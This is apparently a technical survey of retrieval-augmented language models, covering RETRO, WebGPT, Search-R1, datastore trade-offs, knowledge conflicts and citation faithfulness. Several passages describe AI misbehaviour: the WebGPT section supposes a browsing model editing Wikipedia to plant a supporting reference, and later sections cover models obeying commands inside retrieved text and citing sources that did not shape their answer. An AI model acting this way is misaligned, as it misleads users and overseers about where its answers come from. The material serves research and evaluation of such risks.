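The continuations matter because a neighbour resembles the text already present. If a chunk ends halfway through a refund rule, the neighbour may contain the same half, and the neighbour's continuation may contain the rest.

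Cross-attention lets each position in the text draw on the retrieved tokens. If $h$ is the network's internal state at one position and $Y$ holds the encoded tokens, the basic operation is

$$\mathrm{CA}(h,Y)=\mathrm{softmax}(YKQ^{\top}h)\,YV$$

where training sets the matrices $K$, $Q$ and $V$. The product inside the softmax scores how well each retrieved token matches the current position. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of the retrieved information.

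A model that writes from left to right must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. The neighbours retrieved for the first chunk depend on all 64 of its tokens, so if token 10 could use them, they could reveal tokens 11 to 64. RETRO therefore uses no retrieved text at tokens 1 to 63. It uses the first chunk's neighbours from token 64, where it predicts token 65, to token 127, and switches to the second chunk's neighbours at token 128. Training also excludes neighbours from the same document, because one of them could be the chunk the model is about to predict.

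Searching the full 2-trillion-token datastore takes 10 milliseconds and happens only once per chunk. Text retrieved for earlier chunks can still influence later tokens, because the network's ordinary attention carries it forward.

Ram and colleagues say that designs like RETRO were not widely used because they require changing the network and retraining it. Short questions were another difficulty for Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), who in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* reproduced RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters. A question shorter than 64 tokens has no complete chunk before the answer, so the model would have nothing to search with. They fixed this by adding filler tokens on the left.

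They also built a variant called RETRO++, which puts the most relevant passage directly into the main network's input and sends further passages through the encoder. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 40.9% with RETRO, which reads passages only through the encoder, to 54.1% with RETRO++. One possible reason is that RETRO uses retrieved text mainly by copying it, as Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*.

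### Placing passages in the context window

Ram and colleagues put the retrieved text in front of the existing text and left the model unchanged:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\left(x_i\mid[R(x_{<i});x_{<i}]\right)$$

Here $R(x_{<i})$ is the passage retrieved for the text so far, and the square brackets mean that the two pieces of text are joined. The experiments used one passage at a time and replaced it every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. BM25 worked better than the three dense retrievers tested.

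On Wikipedia text, this lowered the perplexity of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 26.3 to 21.5, slightly better than the 22.0 of a 762-million-parameter version without retrieval. The gain was smaller for larger LLaMA models. Perplexity fell from 9.9 to 8.8 with 7 billion parameters, but only from 6.3 to 6.1 with 33 billion. LLaMA's training text included Wikipedia, and the larger model had probably retained more of it.

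The main advantage of this method is convenience. A company can use it with any language model, including one available only through a vendor's interface, and can replace either the model or the retriever without changing the other.

Putting several passages in the context window also lets the model read them together. In the earphones example, one passage gives the refund rule and another gives the exception, so a model with both in its context window can apply the exception to the rule. RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token run the generator with one passage at a time, so no single run can do this.

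Adding retrieved text does not always help, though. Wang and colleagues found that giving retrieved passages to ordinary GPT models could lower their accuracy. Those models were not trained with retrieved text, so the result may not carry over to current assistants. But Asai and colleagues also warn that pasting text into an unmodified model's input leads to answers that the text does not support and makes the model easier to distract with irrelevant passages.

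Pasting passages into the context window also removes the explicit weight on each one. In Lewis and colleagues' formulas, an operator could cap a suspicious passage's contribution to the average by setting its weight to 0.1. In a context window, a passage's influence depends on attention in many layers, and no single setting controls it. The operator can delete the passage and run the question again to see whether the answer changes, but each passage tested requires an extra run.

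An ordinary language model can still weight passages by relevance. *RA-DIT* (2023) describes a system that puts each passage in a separate prompt, runs the prompts in parallel, and averages the output probabilities, weighted by relevance score. This is RAG-Sequence's formula, and it has the same drawback, since no prompt contains more than one passage. The weights also measure relevance rather than trustworthiness, so a forged refund policy that closely matches the question would get a high weight unless the operator lowered it.

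Putting retrieved text in the context window also removes the firm boundary between evidence and instructions, so the model may follow commands contained in a retrieved passage. In RETRO, retrieved text enters through its own encoder, so the network receives it separately from the user's text. In kNN-LM, retrieved text can only raise or lower the probabilities of next tokens. Neither of these designs prevents false text from changing an answer, and nothing suggests that their designers meant them as security measures.

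### Letting the model decide what to look up

All of these designs search automatically. In agentic search, the model chooses what to look up.

Suppose an employee asks whether the company that made a recalled charger also makes any headphones the shop sells. The question doesn't name the company, so one search may find the recall notice but not the headphones. An agent can read the name in the notice and search for it. The process is a loop:

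1. The model reads the question and the results so far.
2. It writes either a new query or an answer.
3. If it writes a query, software runs the search and adds the results to the context window.
4. The loop continues until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For *WebGPT*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, look for words on a page and save quotations. Each step started with a fresh context that held the question, part of the current page and a summary of earlier steps. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote its answer from the question and its saved quotations.

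GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers to the same question, and trained a second model to predict these judgments. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and, with citations removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

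The saved quotations made answers easier to check but did not guarantee good sources. In one case, the system relied on an unreliable page and answered that people can make wishes come true "by the power of thought". The researchers also warned that their training rewarded references that people found convincing, even if these did not fairly reflect the evidence.

They also discussed the risks of live web access. For example, a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model stumbled on it.

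The WebGPT paper judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and GPT-3 was not capable enough to get around these limits. The paper argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence of safety, including for web access during training. It suggested tripwire tests, which try to catch a model exploiting its access early, as one safety measure. The low-risk judgment does not apply to an agent that can submit forms or run code, especially if it uses a much stronger model than GPT-3.

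### Training a model to search

ReAct and IRCoT prompt an existing model to alternate between reasoning and searching. Toolformer and Self-RAG fine-tune a model on examples of when and how to search, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good examples are hard to collect in large numbers. Such examples are also expensive, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers.

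Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used this approach. The model reasons in writing and puts any query between special markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and adds three passages to the text, and the model continues from there. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so individual searches are not scored. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts. The second term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

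The resulting text contains both the model's own words and the retrieved passages. Ordinary training would adjust the model as if it had written both, so Jin and colleagues calculated the training signal only from the tokens the model wrote. This raised average accuracy across seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. Questions in Natural Questions mostly need one fact, while those in the next four sets need several facts combined. The average also includes two sets of simpler questions.

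| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| One search | 34.9 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Repeated search by prompting (IRCoT) | 22.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

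Prompting the model to search repeatedly gave a worse average than searching once. Search-R1 did much better, and it learned to search more often during training. But it also gained 13 points over a single search on Natural Questions, where repeated searching should matter less. Part of that gain probably came from training on similar questions, since Search-R1 had trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and the single-search system had not. On the datasets it had not trained on, accuracy doubled for Bamboogle and more than tripled for MuSiQue, though Search-R1 still got four out of five MuSiQue questions wrong.

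Model size mattered too. When the 3-billion-parameter base model received the same training, it was about as accurate as with a single search on MuSiQue (4.9% against 4.7%) and Bamboogle (8.8% against 8.0%). A version already trained to follow instructions reached 10.3% and 26.4%. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system that also learned to search without examples of reasoning to copy.

These tests used small models and a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the results may not carry over to the much longer searches that research agents run in 2026. On BrowseComp, a deep-research system far outscored GPT-4o with browsing, but the two used different models, so the gap does not measure the effect of search training alone.

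Search-R1's reward is hard to apply to a long research report, which has no single correct wording to match. A lucky guess also earns the same reward as an answer based on the retrieved passages, so the reward alone does not teach a model to follow its sources.

A misleading page can also do more damage in a loop than in a single search. If the first page in the charger example names the wrong manufacturer, the agent will look up that company's headphones next. The final answer can then be wrong even if every later page is accurate.

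## What to store in the model and what in the database

Anyone who builds an assistant has to decide which knowledge to leave in the model's weights and which to keep in a datastore. A refund policy that is private and changes often belongs in the datastore. The meaning of "refund" and the ability to count days belong in the weights, because the model needs them for almost every question. Many facts could go in either place, and the choice affects cost, speed and control as well as accuracy.

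| | In the weights | In the datastore |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Needs more training or an edit, which can damage other knowledge | Replace the document and index it again |
| Deletion | Hard to do and hard to confirm | Delete the passage and every copy of it |
| Provenance | Hard to trace | The system can record where each passage came from |
| Rare facts | Often missing, even from large models | Available if the search finds them |
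| Reasoning | Comes from training | Supplies facts to reason about, but not the skill |
| Speed | No search and a short input | A search and a longer input |
| Cost | Mostly falls in training | Indexing, storage and extra input for every question |

### Updating a fact

In the index swap by Lewis and colleagues, described in the first section, changing the copy of Wikipedia was enough to change which world leaders the system named. It got about 70% right when the index matched the year in question, but only 12% and 4% in the two mismatched cases.

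The experiment replaced all of Wikipedia at once, so the system had no outdated pages to retrieve. A company that replaces one policy at a time may still have older documents that contradict the new policy. Even with the right index, the system got about three in ten answers wrong, so putting a fact in the datastore does not ensure that the system will find and use it.

The system still named 12% of the 2016 leaders when it searched an index made after they had left office. It may have known them from its weights, or it may have read their names in the newer articles, which often mention earlier office-holders. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to delete a fact completely.

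### Rare facts

A larger model remembers more, but mostly about subjects that many people write about. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested this with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a given film, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly without retrieval, and GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. A GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on these questions when given one retrieved paragraph from Wikipedia.

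Across all of PopQA, retrieval changed 17% of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but only 14% of those where it hurt, so a bad search could make the model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly without retrieval.

Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system search only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version, which also had the model write its own background passage for some questions, answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Searching less often also halved the cost of using GPT-3. But popularity is a poor way to decide whether to search for facts that change. For example, the president of Peru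 is a popular subject, and a model that skips the search may name the previous president.

Newer models store more knowledge, so retrieval adds less on public facts. *EAR* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test on which a DeepSeek model scored 83.0% without retrieval, and none of the retrieval methods tested raised that score. One of them raised a Mistral model's score by two to three points.

This also makes retrieval systems hard to evaluate. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) examined questions for which the search had missed some of the necessary evidence. The systems still answered 35% to 71% of these correctly on HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, but 0% of the multi-step questions about another collection, PubLayNet. Prior knowledge is one likely reason for the difference. A company that tests its assistant on well-known facts may credit the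 search with answers that came from the weights.

### Smaller models with large datastores

A smaller model might perform as well as a larger one if a datastore can hold the facts. A system by Lewis and colleagues provided early evidence for this in 2020. Its generator had 400 million parameters, and with retrieval it answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly. T5, with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 34.5%.

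Borgeaud and colleagues made a much larger claim for RETRO, the model that reads retrieved text in its inner layers. They said it performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, with 25 times fewer parameters. They left GPT-3 out of their detailed comparison because Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) already did better than GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, beat both on most parts but gave little or no benefit on maths problems and technical chat logs.

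The figure of 25 counts only parameters. RETRO also had a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, and its index took up 93 terabytes.

A database that large could also contain the test text, which RETRO could then copy. Borgeaud and colleagues addressed this in two steps. They first compared the training and test documents by their 13-token sequences and removed any training document with a similarity score of 0.8 or more.

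They then measured how much overlap remained. They cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found the ten most similar chunks in the training data for each. If $s$ is the length of the longest run of tokens that a test chunk shares with any of these, and $m$ is the length of the test chunk, the overlap is

$$r=\frac{s}{m}$$

They could then score the model only on chunks with an overlap below some limit. At the strictest limit, 12.5%, a 64-token chunk could share at most about eight consecutive tokens with its neighbours. RETRO still predicted these chunks better than a model of similar size without retrieval, although its advantage was larger on chunks with more overlap.

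The paper concluded that copying explained only a modest part of the improvement, but this check measures matching wording, so it would miss a close paraphrase of a test passage. Copying clearly helped on some tests. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched the full database, partly because the first step had missed some overlapping text. As the previous section noted, Norlund and colleagues later concluded that RETRO benefited mainly from copying.

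The index swap and RETRO are now of historical interest. They showed that outside text could replace some of what a model would otherwise have to memorise, but GPT-3 is no longer a useful standard for comparison.

### A scaling law for training and retrieval

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* describes a more controlled test of the trade-off. Singh, Yu and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of different sizes from the same collection, some with text the model had trained on and others with text it had never seen. The same retriever gave each model the top five passages for each question.

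They fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used:

$$L(N,D,R)=P(N,D)-C\,n^{-\delta}\,t^{-\zeta}\,\log(1+\eta\rho)$$

$L$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $R$ is the number of tokens in the datastore. Three of the letters on the right are the same quantities in more convenient units: $n=N/10^9$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $\rho=R/10^9$ is the datastore's size in billions of tokens, and $t=D/(10N)$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The other terms work as follows:

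- $P(N,D)$ is the perplexity without retrieval. It falls towards a minimum as the model gets larger or trains on more text. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval.
- $C$ sets the overall size of that gain on a given benchmark.
- $\delta$ controls the effect of model size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- $\zeta$ controls the effect of training. If it is positive, models with less training for their size gain more.
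- The logarithm makes the gain grow more and more slowly as the datastore gets larger. $\eta$ controls where this slowdown begins.

Both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.604, which means a model with 136 million parameters would gain about 6.5 times as much as one with 3 billion, given the same datastore and the same training per parameter.

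The fitted value of $\eta$ was one million, the highest allowed, on every benchmark. At that value, doubling a datastore from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens increases the gain by only 5%. Because $\eta$ reached this limit, the experiment could not show how small a datastore can be before it stops helping.

The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting results for combinations of model and training that were not used to fit it. For a model size not used to fit it, the error was 11%, mostly because its predictions for the smallest model were poor.

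Quite small datastores gave most of the gain. In the median case, one datastore token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is 3 billion tokens, somewhat less than the 4 billion in the copy of Wikipedia that RETRO searched. A company still can't leave out most of its documents, because other text won't make up for a missing refund policy.

For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Training on a document evidently does not make everything in it easy to recall. But the benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning. For questions about a private policy, the whole gain comes from text the model has never seen.

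The effect of model size reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy instead of perplexity. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks where they could fit the formula to accuracy, larger models with more training gained more. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The probability has risen fivefold, but the model still picks the wrong answer. If a larger model goes from 28% to 33%, the relative increase is much smaller, but the model now picks the right answer. The accuracy result is more relevant to a company that cares about correct answers.

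Retrieval helped little with arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Performance barely changed even when the query included the correct answer. The problems already contained the facts needed to solve them.

The researchers also estimated how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. On Natural Questions, the estimate was 0.23 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. At a hundred, further training adds little, so it would take a lot more training to match even a small gain from retrieval. A model still needs considerable training before it can make good use of the text it retrieves.

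These counts leave out the computation needed to turn the datastore into embeddings, which was 12 times as much as training the smallest model took and about a quarter as much as training the largest. They also leave out the space the five passages take up, which could be the model's entire context window. Singh and colleagues estimated that a million questions would add about 2% to the computation used to train the larger models, so the extra computation for each question adds up to a large amount only in a heavily used system.

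These findings cover only models with at most 3 billion parameters, one retriever and datastores of no more than 20 billion tokens. Some of them differ from the earlier results of Borgeaud and colleagues, who found that the gain from retrieval did not shrink as models grew to 7 billion parameters and kept increasing as the database grew to 1.7 trillion tokens. But they trained their model, RETRO, to use retrieved text, and mostly measured how well it predicted the text of documents rather than how well it answered questions. Neither pattern is a safe basis for predicting how much a current commercial model gains from retrieval.

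### Reading everything instead of searching

Some models can now process a small document collection in a single prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has a context window of about 1.05 million tokens. Putting every document in the prompt avoids the risk that a search will miss a relevant passage, although the model can still overlook it.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the manuals for three factory machines. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano answered 162 safety questions using either a few retrieved passages or all three manuals. The questions had expert-checked answers, and GPT-5 Pro judged the models' responses.

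With the full manuals, the models answered 73.1% correctly, compared with 65.4% when the system searched by meaning, a difference of 25 answers out of 324. GPT-5.4 nano with the full manuals did better than the larger mini model with retrieved passages (70.4% against 67.3%). But providing the full manuals used 26 times as many tokens per question. The benchmark's original collection also contained safety regulations and guidance, which Hamilton and colleagues left out so that the text would fit.

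An extra 8 points may justify the cost when a wrong answer could injure someone, but probably not for a shop assistant that answers thousands of simple questions about refunds.

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier comparisons of retrieval with reading full documents. In one, a Llama 2 model with a short context window and simple retrieval matched a version that read the full document. In another, GPT-4 did better with full documents on several benchmarks. In a third, retrieval could beat full documents if the passages stayed in their original order. Which approach does better therefore depends partly on how well each system is built.

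Training also matters. *LongR* (2026) presents a model trained to find and use evidence in long documents. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, the model beat both a single search and two agents that search repeatedly. One explanation in the paper is that retrieving passages similar to the question can leave out the context that connects them. But the systems also differed in their training, so the result does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

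The type of question is a more useful guide. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when only a few passages matter. For example, one or two passages can answer "How long do customers have to return headphones?", but answering "Which of our policies contradict each other?" may require all the policies. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) explores having the model choose between the two methods for each question.

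Retrieval also works better as a collection grows. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), systems that searched once used about 5,000 to 6,500 tokens per question, whatever the collection's size. An agent that explored the files itself used 226,000 tokens at the smallest size and 343,000 at the largest, and its accuracy fell. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that ten times as many documents made its standard search 87% slower for the slowest 5% of requests, which users are most likely to notice.

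A long context window has much the same advantages as a datastore for updating and deleting documents, because both keep the documents outside the weights. With either one, an operator can replace a refund policy before the next question.

### Does keeping knowledge outside the model make it safer?

One advantage of a datastore is that people can inspect, correct and remove what it contains. If an assistant gives a customer's address to the wrong person, the operator can look for the source record and delete it. Finding and removing the same address in a model's billions of weights is much harder.

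Borgeaud and colleagues discussed the benefits and risks of this in 2021. Language models can already memorise parts of their training data, and a model that can search that data can also copy private text from it directly, such as a medical record. In one of their samples, RETRO was given the opening of *Hamlet* and used retrieved copies to continue the play with only a few mistakes. Without retrieval, it invented the next lines.

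They also described several ways to reduce the risks. An operator could delete private text from the database, or filter out passages that lead to toxic or biased answers. Developers could keep private data only in the database and train the model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much the weights can reveal about any one training example. They did not test these measures, and they warned that retrieval could amplify existing biases and that the way a system selects passages could introduce new ones.

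Deleting a document from the database does not change the model's weights, so anything the model learned from that document in training remains. This applies to RETRO, which searched the same collection of text it had trained on. With retrieval off, RETRO still predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of its size, which suggests that its weights had stored a similar amount. The system by Lewis and colleagues also answered some questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

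The same problem can affect the retailer. If it published its old refund policy online, a vendor may have used that page to train the model, and deleting it from the company's datastore will not remove the 30-day limit from the weights. To check, the company can turn retrieval off and ask the model about the policy in several ways. If the model gives specific details that it could not easily guess, the policy is probably in the weights. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the policy is absent, because a model can fail to recall something in one conversation and produce it in another.

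Deletion works best if developers decide before training which text to keep out of the weights. Singh and colleagues suggest dividing text between the weights and the database, although mainly for efficiency. They also find that a model gains from searching text it has already trained on, which gives developers a reason to put the same document in both places. Anyone who later wants the document removed then has to deal with both copies.

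Keeping knowledge outside the model can also weaken a safety measure. A developer might exclude weapon-making instructions from the training data so that the model never learns them. If the model can search a datastore that contains those instructions, it can still read them. Retrieval could then give a small, cheap model access to knowledge that its developer withheld.

It is unclear how much this would help someone. A 2.7-billion-parameter model could beat GPT-3 on rare facts with one retrieved paragraph, but the answers were usually names or places. Following a technical procedure and noticing mistakes takes more skill, and the accuracy results in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* suggest that smaller models make less use of retrieved text. Neither experiment tested dangerous tasks.

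The operator of a hosted assistant can limit what it searches and block its access to dangerous documents. This control disappears when someone downloads a model and connects it to their own datastore.

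## Whether answers follow their sources

Controlling what goes into a datastore does not control what the model does with it. Suppose the employee asks how long customers have to return headphones, and the current policy gives them 14 days. The assistant can fail in four ways:

- The search misses the right passage. It returns the repair policy, and the model falls back on a typical 30 days.
- The model ignores the right passage. The 14-day rule is in its context window, but it answers 30 days because its training text included the old policy.
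- An irrelevant passage misleads the model. The search also returns a page about deliveries, and the model takes "within 21 days" from it.
- The answer is right but the cited source does not support it. The model answers 14 days and cites the warranty terms, which say nothing about refunds.

A developer can tell most of these failures apart by changing the retrieved passages and running the question again. If adding the right passage by hand fixes the answer, the search failed, often because of a ranking error. If deleting the delivery page fixes it, that page was distracting the model. To find a bad citation, someone has to open the source.

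### When memory and a passage disagree

Researchers study conflicts between parametric memory and retrieved text by starting with a question that the model answers correctly without retrieval. They then give it a passage with a different answer and record which answer it repeats. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes making such a passage either by replacing the correct name in a real document with a wrong one or by having a language model write a new passage that supports the wrong name.

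The second kind is more persuasive. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues compared the two and found that models readily gave up a remembered answer when the opposing passage was coherent. But when the context held passages on both sides, models tended to favour the one that agreed with their memory. So if the retailer's search returns both the current refund policy and the old one from the forgotten folder, a model that learned the old one in training may well use it.

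Whether a model follows a passage also depends on how far the passage is from the truth. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, passages in which figures such as drug doses and sports records had been altered by varying amounts. The models replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was far from the truth, and more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability. A change from 30 days to 14 is small and plausible, so a model will probably accept it. It would accept a forged change to 90 days for much the same reason. The next section covers deliberate falsehoods.

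Some of this competition is visible inside the network. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave small models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the less often the models repeated the false capital. The researchers also traced the two answers to different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads raised the probability of the remembered city, and others raised that of the city in the prompt. By strengthening or weakening a single head, the researchers could make the models give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time. The experiment covered one simple type of fact in GPT-2 and Pythia, so a single head may not have as much effect in a large assistant.

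When two retrieved passages disagree, the model also has to choose between sources. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein tested this with real web pages on disputed questions. Models favoured pages that closely matched the question and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A forum post titled "Can I return headphones?" could therefore outweigh the legal department's policy, unless the operator ranks sources by authority before the model reads them.

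### When there is not enough to go on

If the retrieved text does not settle the question, the assistant should usually decline to answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The test needs no answer key, so a system can apply it to live questions.

Under this definition, two refund policies that give 14 and 30 days are not sufficient context, because nothing shows which one applies. If one of them is dated last week and states that it replaces the other, the context becomes sufficient. The answer can come from combining several passages, but not from guessing at a missing link. The context does not have to be true, so a forged policy that clearly gives 90 days also counts as sufficient.

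Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts in this way. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort questions from three benchmarks and compared how four models handled each group.

Retrieval led the models to decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Overall accuracy rose, but when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also got some questions wrong when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed every error.

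Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text, even unhelpful text, makes a model more confident. Training may add to this confidence, since rewards like Search-R1's penalize a wrong answer no more than a refusal.

Blocking every answer whose context is insufficient would also block many correct ones. The stronger models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training. In other cases the question had only two possible answers, or the passages supplied one missing link and the model filled in the rest from its training.

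Joren and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict wrong answers from two signals: the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that it was right. The operator sets a threshold and the system declines whenever the predicted risk is above it. Two measures describe the result:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{answered}}{\text{asked}},\qquad \text{selective accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{answered}}$$

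If an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 of those right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 80%. A hospital might be more willing than a shop to accept lower coverage for higher selective accuracy. Using both signals raised selective accuracy by 2–10% over the model's confidence alone in the better cases. It didn't help Gemma 2, the smallest model, on the hardest benchmark, where it was right only 18.4% of the time.

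Fine-tuning models to write "I don't know" was less successful, and the tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may decline more sensibly. An operator can run the same check on any model by removing the relevant passage and asking the question again.

### Position and irrelevant text

A model can answer wrongly even when its context is sufficient, if the key sentence is hard to find. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied its position. Accuracy was about 76% when that passage came first, 54% when it was in the middle and 63% when it came last. With no passages, accuracy was 56%, so retrieving the right passage didn't help when it was placed in the middle.

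Newer models seem to handle long inputs better. Giving the model every document worked better than searching, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the small version of LIMIT and with the GPT-5.4 models on the machine manuals. But neither experiment varied where the evidence appeared in the input, so they don't show that the position effect is gone.

Irrelevant text can also cause wrong answers. On PopQA, GPT-3 got some questions wrong when given unhelpful paragraphs, though it had answered them correctly without them. Text on the right topic is more harmful than plainly unrelated text because it looks more like an answer. For a question about refunds, a page about exchanging headphones is more misleading than a staff canteen menu.

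Adding more passages also brings diminishing returns. Joren and colleagues measured how often the context was sufficient when they cut it off at 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens. Going from 2,000 to 6,000 helped modestly, but going to 10,000 hardly helped at all, so the last 4,000 tokens mostly added distractions. For a question that one or two passages can answer, a short list with the best passage at the top is safer.

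### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that a citation should also be faithful, which requires that the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and affected what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization.

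The employee may not care, since the passage supports the answer either way. But when the policy changes, a model that answers from the passage will give the new number, while one that answers from memory may give the old number and cite the same section.

Changing the source is therefore a direct test of faithfulness. If the company changes 14 days to 21 in a test copy, the answer should change, or the model should stop citing that section. Wallat and colleagues instead tested whether adding irrelevant text moves the citation. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from a statement in each answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked again.

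The model cited the passage containing the words 12% of the time when that passage was unrelated, and 57% of the time when the search had returned it but the model had not originally cited it. These figures only count cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the Ledger article was still there.

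They also added a control, which subtracts the rate at which the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it:

$$\text{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for some other sentence. Without planting, 100% of these passages were cited, because the test had selected them for that reason. After planting, 79% to 90% of them appeared somewhere among the new answer's citations, but the planted words had not caused those citations.

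The control rate is zero for passages that were retrieved but not cited, so the effect is real. The citation moved for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions and 14.8% on HAGRID, another set based on Wikipedia. It moved for 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set and only 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The 14% figure comes from a different model, prompt and counting method than the earlier 57%, so it does not correct that figure.

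Neither experiment proves that the original answer came from memory. The model may have read the Ledger article, written its answer and then chosen a citation by matching the wording. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since it does contain the planted words. The test does show that shared wording can decide which source a model cites, so a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

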